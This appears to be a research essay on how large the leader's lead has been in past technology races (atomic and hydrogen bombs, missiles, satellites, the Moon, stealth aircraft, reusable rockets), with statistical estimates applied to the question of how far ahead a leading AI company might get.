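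Kokotajlo has since accepted that the race is closer than he had realised. He still thinks it reasonable to expect one company to be a couple of months ahead within a few years, because an unusually close race will tend to return to a more normal gap. The random-walk model partly supports this, since laboratories that are level today will probably not stay level. But if they copy each other quickly, the normal gap may be very small.

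Past races between AI companies may be a poor guide if companies stop releasing their best models. Rivals can study and distil a model that is on sale, but OpenBrain keeps its most capable systems for its own research. Benn's argument about customers also weakens in that case, because a company doesn't need to use its computers to run a model for customers if it isn't selling that model.

Whether the lead grows then depends largely on whether copying speeds up along with research. Suppose research becomes ten times as fast but a secret still takes six months to reach a rival. Each secret then gives the leader the equivalent of five years' progress at the old pace, instead of six months'. If AI also makes copying ten times as fast, rivals get the secret after about 18 days, and the leader gains the same six months' progress as before.

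## How large were the leads in the nuclear and space races?

The United States and the Soviet Union raced to a series of military and space milestones between 1945 and 1969. Most of these milestones were explosions or launches, so we know their dates exactly. The winner's lead was just over four years for the atomic bomb and 23 days for the first person in space. Only the United States has landed people on the Moon.

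| Milestone | First | Second | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, 16 July 1945 | USSR, 29 August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb, loosely defined | US, 1 November 1952 | USSR, 12 August 1953 | 9 months |
| Hydrogen bomb, strictly defined | US, 1 November 1952 | USSR, 22 November 1955 | 37 months |
| Intercontinental missile, full-range flight | USSR, 21 August 1957 | US, 28 November 1958 | 15 months |
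| Satellite | USSR, 4 October 1957 | US, 31 January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | USSR, 12 April 1961 | US, 5 May 1961 | 23 days |
| Person in orbit | USSR, 12 April 1961 | US, 20 February 1962 | 10 months |
| Soft landing on the Moon | USSR, 3 February 1966 | US, 2 June 1966 | 4 months |
| People on the Moon | US, 20 July 1969 | Nobody by December 2026 | Over 57 years |

According to OSTI's *Nuclear Proliferation (1949-Present)*, an official history from the US Department of Energy, Britain first tested a fission bomb in October 1952, France in February 1960 and China in October 1964. China then overtook France by testing a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, 14 months before France did. China took 32 months to go from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb, while France took eight and a half years.

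The choice of milestone can even change which country came first. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, adapts a table by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that dates intercontinental missiles to 1959 for the United States and 1960 for the Soviet Union, the reverse of the order above. The Soviet Union was the first to fly one, but the table's years fit the dates when each country first had missiles ready for use.

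### Five attempts at the bomb

Ord calls the atomic bomb something of a natural experiment, because five great powers tried to build one during the Second World War: the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan. They started almost level. German chemists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei, in December 1938 and published the result almost immediately. By April 1939, French physicists had published evidence that fission could sustain a chain reaction.

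The five countries differed enormously in commitment. Germany had a secret project by the end of April 1939, and Britain followed in 1940. Japan's programme began in earnest in 1941 and quickly grew to about 100 researchers. The Soviet Union cut back its work when Germany invaded in 1941, and in 1943 its project had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. The American project employed about 125,000 people at its peak.

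The United States was slow to make that commitment. For three years a small committee under Lyman Briggs ran its programme and spent about $15 million in total. Britain sent the MAUD report, summarising its scientists' case that a bomb was practical, but Briggs filed it away without showing it to the American scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, then helped persuade Washington to act. In September 1942 the project got top priority and a new head, General Leslie Groves. It spent $1.8 billion over the next three years, more than a hundred times as much as in the previous three.

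The whole programme still cost only as much as nine days of American war spending. Other governments held back partly because nobody knew how much they would have to spend. The MAUD report estimated that a plant that could make ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times that. Ord compares the decision to an auction in which the losing bidders also have to pay. A government that spent half of what a bomb required would have got nothing.

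The Americans could also afford to try several routes at once. A bomb needs either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is very hard to separate from the common form, or plutonium, which a nuclear reactor makes from the common form. The United States pursued both, and tried several ways of separating uranium. It dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and, three days later, a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. A competitor that can afford several routes finishes when the fastest one does, while a poorer competitor has to choose one without knowing which will be fastest.

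German scientists mismeasured the properties of graphite and concluded that it wouldn't work in a reactor. That left them dependent on heavy water, a rare form of water that came mainly from one Norwegian plant, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. British scientists made the same mistake, but the Americans corrected them.

### Where the 49 months came from

The Soviet Union fully committed to its atomic project only after Hiroshima. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, dates this commitment to a decree of 20 August 1945, which set up a special committee and a new organisation to run the work.

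| Stage | US | USSR | Soviet delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | September 1942 | August 1945 | 35 months |
| First chain reaction in a reactor | December 1942 | December 1946 | 49 months |
| First bomb test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 49 months |

The Soviet Union's later commitment accounts for 35 months of the 49-month American lead, and the other 14 had accumulated by the time the first Soviet reactor started. The Soviet Union took 32 months to go from its first reactor to its first bomb, compared with 31 for the United States, so the lead barely changed during that stage.

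The two programmes started from different positions, so the 14 months should not be read as a measure of Soviet inefficiency. The American programme was already well advanced when it received large-scale funding, because the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues had been doing reactor experiments for years before September 1942. The Soviet Union had just fought a ruinous war on its own territory and had very little uranium.

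The American bomb also affected when the Soviet effort began. Ord thinks one of the most important secrets was that an atomic bomb was feasible, and Hiroshima revealed it to everyone. If the United States had taken two years longer, the Soviet Union would probably have committed later too. So we can't treat the two finishing times as independent, or assume that the Americans could have delayed by four years and still won.

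### Captured uranium

In May 1945, the main Soviet atomic laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide. Its first research reactor would need 46 tons of uranium, and the first reactor to produce plutonium for bombs would need 150.

The Soviet Union found much of this in Germany. According to Oleynikov, about 40 Soviet atomic scientists went there after the fighting ended, at a time when the Soviet programme's only laboratory had fewer than 100 staff. Two of them, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, learned from a company manager under interrogation that a large stock of uranium was in a town called Neustadt. The Soviet zone had ten towns with that name, and the physicists found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in the tenth one they visited.

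The teams brought home about 300 tons of uranium compounds. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet programme, thought this had saved a year. A declassified CIA assessment estimated that German specialists at Elektrostal, near Moscow, probably brought forward the production of uranium metal by 6 to 12 months.

The United States and Britain had tried to prevent this by buying up uranium around the world, and by the end of the war they controlled about 90 per cent of the high-grade ore. But low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control. The Soviet Union used hundreds of thousands of prisoners to mine ore that was often only 1 or 2 per cent uranium.

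### What the spies saved

Soviet spies gave their government a very full picture of the American and British work. John Cairncross, a British official, passed on a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, at about the time American scientists saw the report. In 1943, Soviet physicists learned from intelligence reports that a reactor could run on ordinary uranium and would produce plutonium for a bomb. They had thought reactors were out of reach because they had considered only designs that mixed the uranium evenly with another material, and those designs need enriched uranium.

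The most valuable spy was probably Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. He described in detail how to compress plutonium with an inward explosion, or implosion, which was the hardest part of the design. According to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project (1940-1945)*, two other spies, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, were at Los Alamos at the same time, and none of the three knew about the others. The Soviet Union could therefore check their reports against each other. The bomb it tested in 1949 was almost identical to the first American one.

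The usual estimate is that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. OSTI puts the saving at 12 to 18 months or more. On these figures, the American lead would have been five to six years without the spies.

The effect may have been smaller. Wellerstein, in *Proliferation, Nuclear*, points out that Soviet administrators didn't fully trust the stolen information and made their scientists reproduce it independently. He also says the supply of raw materials was the main limit on the first Soviet bomb. If so, knowing the design early would have saved little time, because the scientists had to wait for the plutonium anyway. The year that Kurchatov credited to German uranium and the year or two that others credit to spying may also overlap, so adding them would probably exaggerate the time saved.

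Part of the two-year estimate comes from the Soviet Union learning about plutonium in 1943 instead of August 1945. But the Soviets had neither the uranium nor the political commitment to make much use of that knowledge before August 1945. I give more weight to the design information, because it let a programme short of plutonium copy a bomb that was known to work.

The United States also made a good deal of information public. On 12 August 1945 it published the Smyth Report, which described how to separate uranium and make plutonium but left out implosion. Groves wanted the report to make clear what scientists could and could not discuss. The first edition accidentally mentioned a problem that could shut down a reactor, and the second left the sentence out. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

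Ord estimates that key ideas took between about two months and two years to leak, despite wartime security. The 49-month lead was much longer because working out how to build a bomb was only part of the work. Scientific research, both theoretical and practical, accounted for about 8 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost. Most of the rest went on factories, which the Soviet Union had to build for itself.

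### The race with Germany

The Americans who started the project feared a German bomb and were not racing the Soviet Union. Fear of a German bomb was also the original motive in Britain (Wellerstein, 2015, *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*). Many of the scientists who pressed for a programme were Jewish refugees from Europe who knew how good German physics was.

Germany was ahead in some respects. In April 1942 its scientists built an experimental reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. But they didn't use the result to argue for a much larger programme. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, by the end of 1942, when the American effort was becoming enormous, Germany had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed.

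The Allies took nearly two years to find out that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an American intelligence mission that followed the advancing armies, reached that conclusion in November 1944. Ord finds it surprising that the Allies had done so little spying on the German programme before then, given how much effort they put into bombing its heavy water supply. By November 1944 the American project had spent most of its money. It continued for the remaining eight months, and officials were now thinking about Japan and the Soviet Union.

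Germany can't have been close to building a bomb when the war ended. *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, by the CIA scientist Lowenhaupt, says that German physicists were then just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Fermi's team had achieved one 29 months before Germany surrendered, and the United States then needed another 31 months and a vast industrial effort to make a bomb. Germany had no comparable industry for producing plutonium or uranium-235. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) therefore can't be right when it remarks in passing that Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, had been on the verge of building a bomb.

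Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to act, said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail. But Ord thinks that racing was reasonable given what people knew. Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States did on the bomb, so it could have afforded a serious attempt. Its main weakness was a shortage of exceptional scientists, partly because the Nazis had driven many of them out.

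Both views can be correct, because they judge the decision at different times. Starting the project in 1939 or 1942 was a sensible precaution against a rival whose progress nobody could see. By late 1944 there was good evidence that the rival had dropped out, but very few people besides the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project because of it.

### An estimate that was four years out

After the war, the Americans made the opposite mistake and thought the Soviet Union was further behind than it was. In October 1946, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates first predicted that the Soviets would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. It later judged mid-1953 the most likely date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. Steury notes that the office repeated this prediction in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

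The prediction implied an American lead of about eight years, nearly twice the real one. British intelligence forecast January 1951, which was closer but still too late. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a 1948 version of the American forecast, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a bomb was "remotely possible".

The analysts relied heavily on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable uranium. They discounted better evidence from a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, who reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons in a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except producing uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts worked out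 that this implied two large plutonium reactors, but decided that the Soviet Union couldn't have the ore to run them.

Steury also blames the practice of using the American programme as a timetable for the Soviet one. He thinks it was a poor guide because the Soviet Union knew that a bomb would work and had help from spies and German scientists. The dates suggest that it was a better guide than he thinks. In June 1947, the office assumed that the Soviet Union had at most just reached the stage of Fermi's reactor of December 1942. The Americans had taken 31 months from there to a bomb, so the office's worst case was January 1950.

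The Soviet reactor had started on 25 December 1946. Adding 31 months gives a bomb in the summer of 1949, which is when the Soviets tested one. The timetable was accurate, but the analysts had the wrong starting date and didn't believe the answer. This suggests that finding out which stage a rival has reached may be more useful for estimating a lead today than arguing about how fast the rival will progress.

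The United States quickly learned that its monopoly had ended. On 3 September 1949, five days after the Soviet test, an American aircraft collected radioactive debris from it high in the atmosphere.

### What the monopoly was worth

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for 49 months, longer than the lead of four months to three years that Kokotajlo thought might give an AI project a decisive advantage. Yet the United States didn't use its monopoly to dominate the Soviet Union, or even to stop it from building a bomb.

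One reason is that the United States had few bombs: 9 in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. A trained team needed about two days to assemble each one, and slow propeller-driven bombers would have had to carry them a long way past Soviet defences. According to Ord's figures, conventional bombing had killed about half a million Soviet civilians during the war, and the country had kept fighting. The first few atomic bombs would have killed a great many people without necessarily defeating the Soviet army, which could have advanced into western Europe in response.

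Politics also limited how the United States could use its lead. Some Americans, including the mathematician John von Neumann, argued for attacking before the Soviet Union could build an arsenal, but the government would have had to kill huge numbers of people in a country that had recently been its ally. Even threats worked badly. In September 1945 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his "hip pocket" if Molotov kept stalling, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. He apparently meant it as a joke, and it didn't make Molotov any easier to deal with.

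The United States also failed to turn its lead into an agreement. In 1946 it proposed that other countries give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections, after which it would eventually destroy its own. The Soviet Union, already working on a bomb, refused. Its counterproposal didn't include inspections, and President Truman wouldn't give up American weapons on those terms.

The monopoly didn't prevent Soviet advances in Europe either. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that summer the Soviet Union blockaded the roads and railways into West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but the ones it sent couldn't carry atomic bombs. The United States broke the blockade with an airlift of food and coal.

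The bomb still helped to end the war with Japan, though historians disagree about how much, because the Soviet Union declared war on Japan in the same week. It also let the United States cut its forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947, while the Soviet army remained large. Warren and Siracusa (2021) write in *The End of the U.S. Nuclear Monopoly* that all Western military strategies against possible Soviet aggression relied on the monopoly.

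It is hard to know whether the bomb deterred an attack. CIA analysts consistently reported in those years that Soviet moves were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West, and Steury thinks later research has vindicated them. If the Soviet Union never intended to invade, the bomb may have done more to reassure western Europe than to restrain Stalin.

The American lead time ended with the monopoly, but the margin in weapons kept growing. By 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union had a handful. The larger margin was probably less useful, though, because an adversary with five bombs is much more dangerous to attack than one with none.

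### Nine months or three years?

A fission bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms, and a hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy by fusing light ones. The United States exploded the first hydrogen device on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used fusion nine months later, in August 1953, which shocked the Americans again. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes CIA historians who called those nine months "scant".

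But the two devices were of different types. The Soviet one got most of its energy from fission, and OSTI classes it as a "boosted" fission bomb. The United States had tested its own boosted bomb in May 1951, so its lead for that type was 27 months. The Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, 37 months after the United States.

A third comparison, based on when each country dropped a hydrogen bomb from an aircraft, puts the Soviet Union ahead. It did so in November 1955, and the United States followed in May 1956. No aircraft could have dropped the American device of 1952, which was the size of a small building and needed refrigeration to keep its fuel liquid. Depending on the definition, the American lead was 37 months, 27 months, nine months or minus six months. The 37-month figure seems the fairest for the invention itself, because it compares devices with the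 same basic design.

The lead was shorter for the hydrogen bomb than for the fission bomb, mainly because the Soviet Union started sooner. Its physicists were working on a fusion design in 1948, before Truman announced in January 1950 that the United States would build a hydrogen bomb. They also depended less on spies. According to a Kirkus Reviews summary of his book, the historian David Holloway regards the Soviet hydrogen bomb as largely the Soviets' own work. The decisive idea was to use radiation from a fission bomb to compress a separate fusion stage. American scientists had this idea in early 1951 and Soviet scientists in 1954, and each country then took about 20 months to test a bomb based on it.

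### Missiles and satellites

The Soviet Union won the next races partly because it was further behind on warheads. Early hydrogen warheads were heavy, and the R-7, the first Soviet intercontinental missile, had to carry about five tonnes. American planners expected much lighter warheads by the time their missile was ready, so they designed the smaller Atlas. The Soviet Union therefore had a far more powerful rocket, which was better suited to launching spacecraft.

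The Soviet R-7 and the American Atlas missiles both failed on their first flights in 1957. The R-7 flew about 6,000 kilometres that August, although its dummy warhead broke up on the way down. The Atlas flew its full range in November 1958.

The Soviet Union got little military benefit from this 15-month lead. The R-7 needed a huge launch pad and hours of preparation, and the government decided not to build many. American officials feared a "missile gap" and expected hundreds of Soviet missiles by the early 1960s. By late 1961 they had learned that the Soviet Union had only a handful, while the United States had about 40. The Americans had hurried to catch a rival that wasn't trying to get further ahead, the same kind of mistake they had made in the race with Germany.

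The first satellite race was closer than the Soviet Union's four-month lead suggests, and the United States could probably have won it. In September 1956, a rocket built for the US Army by Wernher von Braun's team climbed to about 1,100 kilometres. With a working final stage in place of a dummy, it might have put a satellite into orbit a year before Sputnik. But the government had chosen a navy project, Vanguard, partly because it didn't want a satellite to interfere with missile work.

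The Soviet Union was more determined to be first. When its planned scientific satellite fell behind schedule, the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, replaced it with a much simpler one. Sputnik weighed 84 kilograms and did little more than transmit a radio signal. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik and then a second satellite, which carried a dog, the American government let von Braun's team attempt a launch. The Vanguard rocket exploded on its launch pad in December 1957, and von Braun's rocket launched the 14-kilogram Explorer 1 eight weeks later.

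### Twenty-three days

Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April 1961. Alan Shepard went into space on 5 May, on a 15-minute flight that did not reach orbit.

Shepard might have flown before Gagarin if von Braun's team had not insisted on an extra safety test. In January 1961, a rocket like the one Shepard would use had carried a chimpanzee, but it burned its fuel too quickly and flew higher and further than planned. Shepard was ready to take the next flight, but the team flew it without a passenger. That test succeeded on 24 March, 19 days before Gagarin's flight.

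Launching Shepard earlier wouldn't have changed who reached orbit first, because his Redstone rocket was too weak to get there. The United States needed the Atlas. An Atlas carrying an empty capsule failed in April 1961, and John Glenn didn't orbit until February 1962. The Soviet R-7 could lift a spacecraft of nearly five tonnes, more than three times the weight of Glenn's. The Soviet Union led by 23 days in putting a person in space and by ten months in putting one in orbit, almost entirely because of the difference between the rockets.

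By 1966, the Soviet Union's lead in robotic Moon landings had narrowed to four months. After three years of failed attempts, its Luna 9 mission dropped a 99-kilogram capsule, cushioned by airbags, onto the surface in February. The American Surveyor 1 was more than two years late, mainly because of trouble with its rocket's upper stage, but it landed in June on the first attempt. Its landing was gentler and more controlled, which made it better preparation for landing people.

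### The Moon

The United States won the last race by choosing a more distant goal, a crewed Moon landing. In April 1961, President Kennedy asked what the country could do in space to beat the Soviet Union. Von Braun replied that a Moon landing offered an excellent chance, because it would require a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviet Union had. Neither country had such a rocket, so the Soviet Union's R-7 rocket would give it much less of an advantage.

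Kennedy announced the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961. The Soviet government didn't approve its own landing programme until August 1964, 38 months later. That delay was close to the 35-month gap between the two countries' full commitments to the atomic bomb, and it was just as damaging. By 1966 NASA was spending more than 4 per cent of the US federal budget.

The United States had begun to overtake the Soviet Union before the Moon landing. Between March 1965 and November 1966, it flew ten two-person Gemini missions to practise techniques needed for a Moon trip. In March 1966 it became the first to dock two spacecraft, 19 months before the Soviet Union did so. The Soviet Union launched no one between March 1965 and April 1967, and the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died on its first crewed flight after that gap.

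Soviet design teams also competed for money instead of working together. Korolev quarrelled with the country's leading engine designer over fuel, so his N1 Moon rocket had to use 30 smaller engines in its first stage. Korolev died in January 1966. To save time and money, his successors never tested the complete first stage on the ground, and all four N1 launches failed. The second destroyed its launch pad on 3 July 1969, 17 days before Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon.

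The race had looked closer from the American side. In September 1968, the Soviet Union sent a spacecraft carrying tortoises around the Moon and brought it back. American intelligence thought a crewed flight might follow within months. This was one reason NASA sent the Apollo 8 crew to orbit the Moon that December, earlier than planned and without a lander, which wasn't ready.

The Soviet Union stopped work on the N1 in 1974 and for years denied that it had been racing. No country except the United States has landed people on the Moon. China aims to do so by 2030, which would make the American lead about 60 years. That would be a poor measure of how far behind the Soviet programme was in 1969, because the Soviet Union gave up before landing anyone.

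## What can the historical leads tell us about races in general?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the risks of advanced AI, Nick Bostrom used several of these races to estimate the usual lag between the first country to acquire a technology and the second. His table, which Ord adapted, lists when ten countries acquired six strategically important technologies. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises his conclusion as a gap of "a few months to a few years".

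| Technology | Bostrom's estimate | From first tests or flights |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | 36 months | 37 months |
| Satellite | 4 months | 4 months |
| Person in space | 1 month | 23 days |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 months | 15 months, with the other country ahead |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | 60 months | About 60 months |

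Bostrom lists 1953 as the year of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, but his 36-month lag ends with the test of November 1955. His four-month lag for intercontinental missiles runs from September 1959, when the American Atlas entered service, to January 1960, when the Soviet R-7 did.

Bostrom thought that lags had shortened over the centuries because knowledge now spreads faster. In an early case, China kept silk-making from Europe for more than two thousand years. (He dates its arrival in Byzantium to 522, but historians usually put it in the early 550s.) He doubted that lags would ever shrink to nothing, because some projects will happen to have better staff or ideas, and a rival may need many months to switch to a better approach even if it can see what the leader is doing.

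### Seven leads

Adding the four-month Soviet lead in soft landings on the Moon to the six leads in the right-hand column gives seven leads, with an average of 24 months. Suppose they are independent draws from an exponential distribution. Twice their total, divided by the true mean, then follows a chi-squared distribution with 14 degrees of freedom, a standard distribution that lies between 5.6 and 26.1 in 95 per cent of samples. The total is 170 months, so

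lower limit = 2 × 170 / 26.1 = 13 months

upper limit = 2 × 170 / 5.6 = 60 months

The true mean could therefore be anywhere from about half to two and a half times the estimate. Narrowing this range to within 20 per cent of the estimate would take data from roughly a hundred races.

The exponential distribution fits the seven leads well. Its standard deviation equals its mean, and for the seven leads both are 24 months. But a lognormal distribution with a median of 11 months and a log-spread of 1.6 fits about equally well, and it makes very long leads more likely. The probability of a lead of more than ten years is 0.7 per cent under the exponential and 7 per cent under the lognormal. Seven races are too few to determine whether such a lead should be expected about once in 150 races or once in fifteen.

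Even the wide interval is too narrow, because the seven leads aren't independent. The same two countries competed in all seven races, and the Soviet Union won four of them with versions of one rocket, the R-7. If the seven leads contain only as much information as three independent ones, the interval runs from 10 months to almost 10 years.

### Why two competitors aren't enough

These races had only two serious competitors, so they can't show how the lead depends on N. We can scale any of the distributions of finishing times considered earlier to give an average lead of 24 months between two competitors. With five competitors and the same scales, the expected lead would be 14 months for normal finishing times, 12 for uniform, 6 for exponential and 3 for a power law with α = 2.

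The variation among the leads gives some evidence about how finishing times are distributed. With two competitors, the standard deviation of the lead equals its mean if finishing times are exponential, but is only 71 per cent of the mean if they are uniform and 76 per cent if they are normal. The seven leads match the exponential. However, they come from technologies of very different difficulty, and pooling easy and hard races increases the variation whatever the distribution. To identify the distribution, we would need many races to develop comparable technologies, some with two competitors and some with more, and the historical record doesn't contain them.

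Bostrom observed in a note that if finishing times are normally distributed, the expected gap between first and second shrinks very slowly as the number of competitors, N, grows. He also thought that few technologies attract more than a handful of serious competitors. That is probably true of expensive military projects, but it means that the historical record has the fewest examples of races with many competitors, where the distributions differ most.

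### The order of the nuclear powers

The fission bomb is a partial exception, because five countries had tested one by 1964. Britain tested its first bomb 37 months after the Soviet Union, France 88 months after Britain, and China 56 months after France. We can compare these gaps with those each distribution predicts.

If five finishing times are exponential with mean θ, the gaps after the first finish average θ/4, θ/3, θ/2 and θ. If the times are uniform, all the gaps have the same average. The table scales both predictions to the actual total of 230 months.

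| Gap | Actual (months) | Exponential times | Uniform times |
|---|---|---|---|
| US to USSR | 49 | 28 | 57.5 |
| USSR to Britain | 37 | 37 | 57.5 |
| Britain to France | 88 | 55 | 57.5 |
| France to China | 56 | 110 | 57.5 |

The actual gaps look more like the uniform prediction, but individual gaps vary so much that this is weak evidence. With the best-fitting scale for each distribution, the four gaps are only about 2.6 times as probable under uniform times as under exponential times.

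The comparison also assumes exactly five competitors. Bostrom's table lists ten countries that have built, or may have built, a fission bomb. With ten competitors and exponential times, the first four expected gaps would be 47, 53, 60 and 70 months, which are also nearly even.

A more serious problem is that the countries didn't start together. Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947, France at the end of 1954 and China in January 1955. The United States took 34 months from full commitment to its first test, the Soviet Union 48, France 62, Britain 69 and China 117. Measured this way, France moves ahead of Britain, the gaps become 14, 14, 7 and 48 months, and the two distributions fit about equally well. The test dates mostly reflect when governments decided to build a bomb, which has little to do with luck in research.

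The later countries also did not work independently of the earlier ones. The Soviet Union copied a stolen American design, British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and China had Soviet technical help until 1959. Each transfer shortened a gap by an unknown amount, so even if the gaps matched one of the distributions perfectly, we would not know how large they would have been among five isolated competitors.

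### Which races people remember

A race is more likely to become famous if the finish looked close. Suppose leads are exponentially distributed with a true average of four years, but people remember only races won by five years or less. The remembered leads would average 24 months, the same as the average of the seven leads in the sample, none of which is longer than five years. This kind of selection could therefore make the average lead look half as long as it is.

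The choice of milestone affects the average lead less than the lead in any single race. Using the first Soviet bomb with any fusion and the deployment dates for missiles lowers the average to 19 months. Using the first person in orbit instead of the first person in space raises it to 26 months.

Abandoned races have a much larger effect on the estimate. The Moon landing is missing from the seven leads because nobody has finished second. If leads are exponentially distributed, the standard way to include an unfinished race is to add the waiting time so far to the total and still divide by seven. Adding the 57 years since Apollo 11 raises the estimated average from 24 months to just over ten years. If we count only the wait until 1974, when the Soviet Union stopped work on its Moon rocket, the estimate is 33 months.

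Neither figure is right. The method assumes that the runner-up's reason for stopping is unrelated to how far behind it was, but competitors often give up because they are losing. Leaving out the Moon race is worse, because that assumes it provides no evidence about long leads.

The atomic bomb race also has missing competitors. According to *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023), scientists in Germany, France, the Soviet Union, Japan, Britain and the United States all realised that a fission bomb might be possible. Germany and Japan started work on a bomb before most of the countries that eventually built one, but they never built one themselves, so they don't appear in the sequence of nuclear powers.

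Some races are missing from the historical data because the leader kept its work secret, which is easiest to do with a mathematical invention. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at a British intelligence agency, devised essentially the same encryption method that three American academics invented independently in 1977 and named RSA. Britain's lead was about four years, but the agency didn't reveal it until 1997. Bostrom thought mathematical inventions like this might resemble AI more than bombs do, because they need no new factories.

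### Radar and stealth

*The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017), a US Air Force thesis, estimates that the military advantage from new technology lasted about nine months for British early-warning radar, less than five years for the American atomic bomb and nearly twenty years for American stealth aircraft.

Not all of these figures are lead times. The nine months for radar is Brow's estimate of how long Britain had the upper hand because it connected its radar stations to a central command that could send fighters where they were needed. Britain's radar equipment itself was behind Germany's. German sets were more accurate and used shorter wavelengths than Britain's Chain Home stations, which used a 12-metre wavelength. Brow equates the nine months with the Battle of Britain, which historians usually date to less than four months.

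An advantage can end long before the runner-up finishes, because rivals may find a way around a technology without copying it. The American F-117 stealth aircraft became operational in 1983 and China's J-20 in 2017, so the lead time was about 34 years. But Brow dates the end of the stealth advantage to 2002, when no rival had a stealth aircraft in service. That year, an American think tank published its first papers on how China and Russia might keep American forces at a distance.

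The American lead in stealth aircraft was so long partly because rivals didn't know it was worth competing. A radar's range depends on the fourth root of how strongly a target reflects its signal, so reducing the range tenfold requires cutting the reflection by a factor of 10,000. Most designers in the early 1970s concluded that trying to reduce the reflection was a waste of effort. Engineers at the American company Lockheed found that flat, angled surfaces could achieve huge reductions, and the government hid the programme's existence. Alan Brown, one of the engineers, said that secrecy was meant partly to stop an adversary from learning that someone had solved the problem. Lockheed had drawn on a Soviet physicist's published work, which the Soviet Union had chosen not to develop in this way.

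Brow concludes that how long an advantage lasts "depends", and ranks the use of technology within a wider strategy and an unstable political situation above secrecy and industrial capacity. Three cases can't support a ranking of four factors, since many other rankings would fit them equally well. The low rank for secrecy is also hard to reconcile with his own account of stealth.

### Leads of three years or more

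In his 2019 essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year lead was normal for technology projects, especially the rare ones with massive funding. While working on a follow-up, he asked readers for examples of companies or research projects at least three years ahead of their nearest competitor, and ideally for statistics. He excluded niches where nobody else wanted to compete.

The replies offered examples instead of statistics. One person suggested Google's search engine, which rivals with far less money had failed to match in more than a decade. Another suggested Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where staff in the 1970s had personal computers with windows and a mouse years before the public did. A third pointed to specialised database software, but added that a better design is not necessarily a technological lead.

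Another reply objected more generally that a project that is far ahead is often hard to distinguish from one that has gone in a direction nobody else values. NASA could be called fifty years ahead in sending people to the Moon, but other countries had mostly decided that it wasn't worth doing. Well-funded rivals may also be waiting to see whether the leader's project proves worthwhile before they spend anything.

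Reusable rockets show that a lead can be long even when rivals want to compete. SpaceX first landed the booster of an orbital rocket in December 2015. Blue Origin, founded two years before SpaceX, did so in November 2025, almost ten years later. According to CSIS's *How Important Is Blue Origin's Second New Glenn Launch?* (2025), no other organisation had done this by then. Adding this lead to the seven would raise the average from 24 months to 36.

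The choice of milestone matters here too. *New Glenn successfully launches Escapade orbiters AND lands 1st stage* reports that Blue Origin had landed a smaller rocket, which reached space but not orbit, about a decade earlier. That landing came four weeks before SpaceX's, so Blue Origin was about a month ahead if it counts, and about a decade behind if only orbital rockets do.

Kokotajlo asked only for long leads, so the answers have the opposite bias to a list of famous races. They show that leads of three years or more happen in modern technology, including between private companies. We can't tell from them how common such leads are, because nobody counted the projects with shorter leads.

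### Technologies without a finish line

Scott Alexander objects in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that most important technologies never had a winner. Electricity, cars and computers developed through many small improvements. Some inventors got rich, but the balance of power between countries didn't change, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or doesn't. He compares AI to stealth bombers, saying that America's enemies had slightly worse planes. In his view, a developer two years behind would have a somewhat worse AI system instead of none. He makes an exception for a sudden takeoff, in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead becomes enormous overnight.

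Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued in a contribution to KatjaGrace's post that new technologies usually spread because their owners gain more by selling them widely than by keeping them to themselves. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world.

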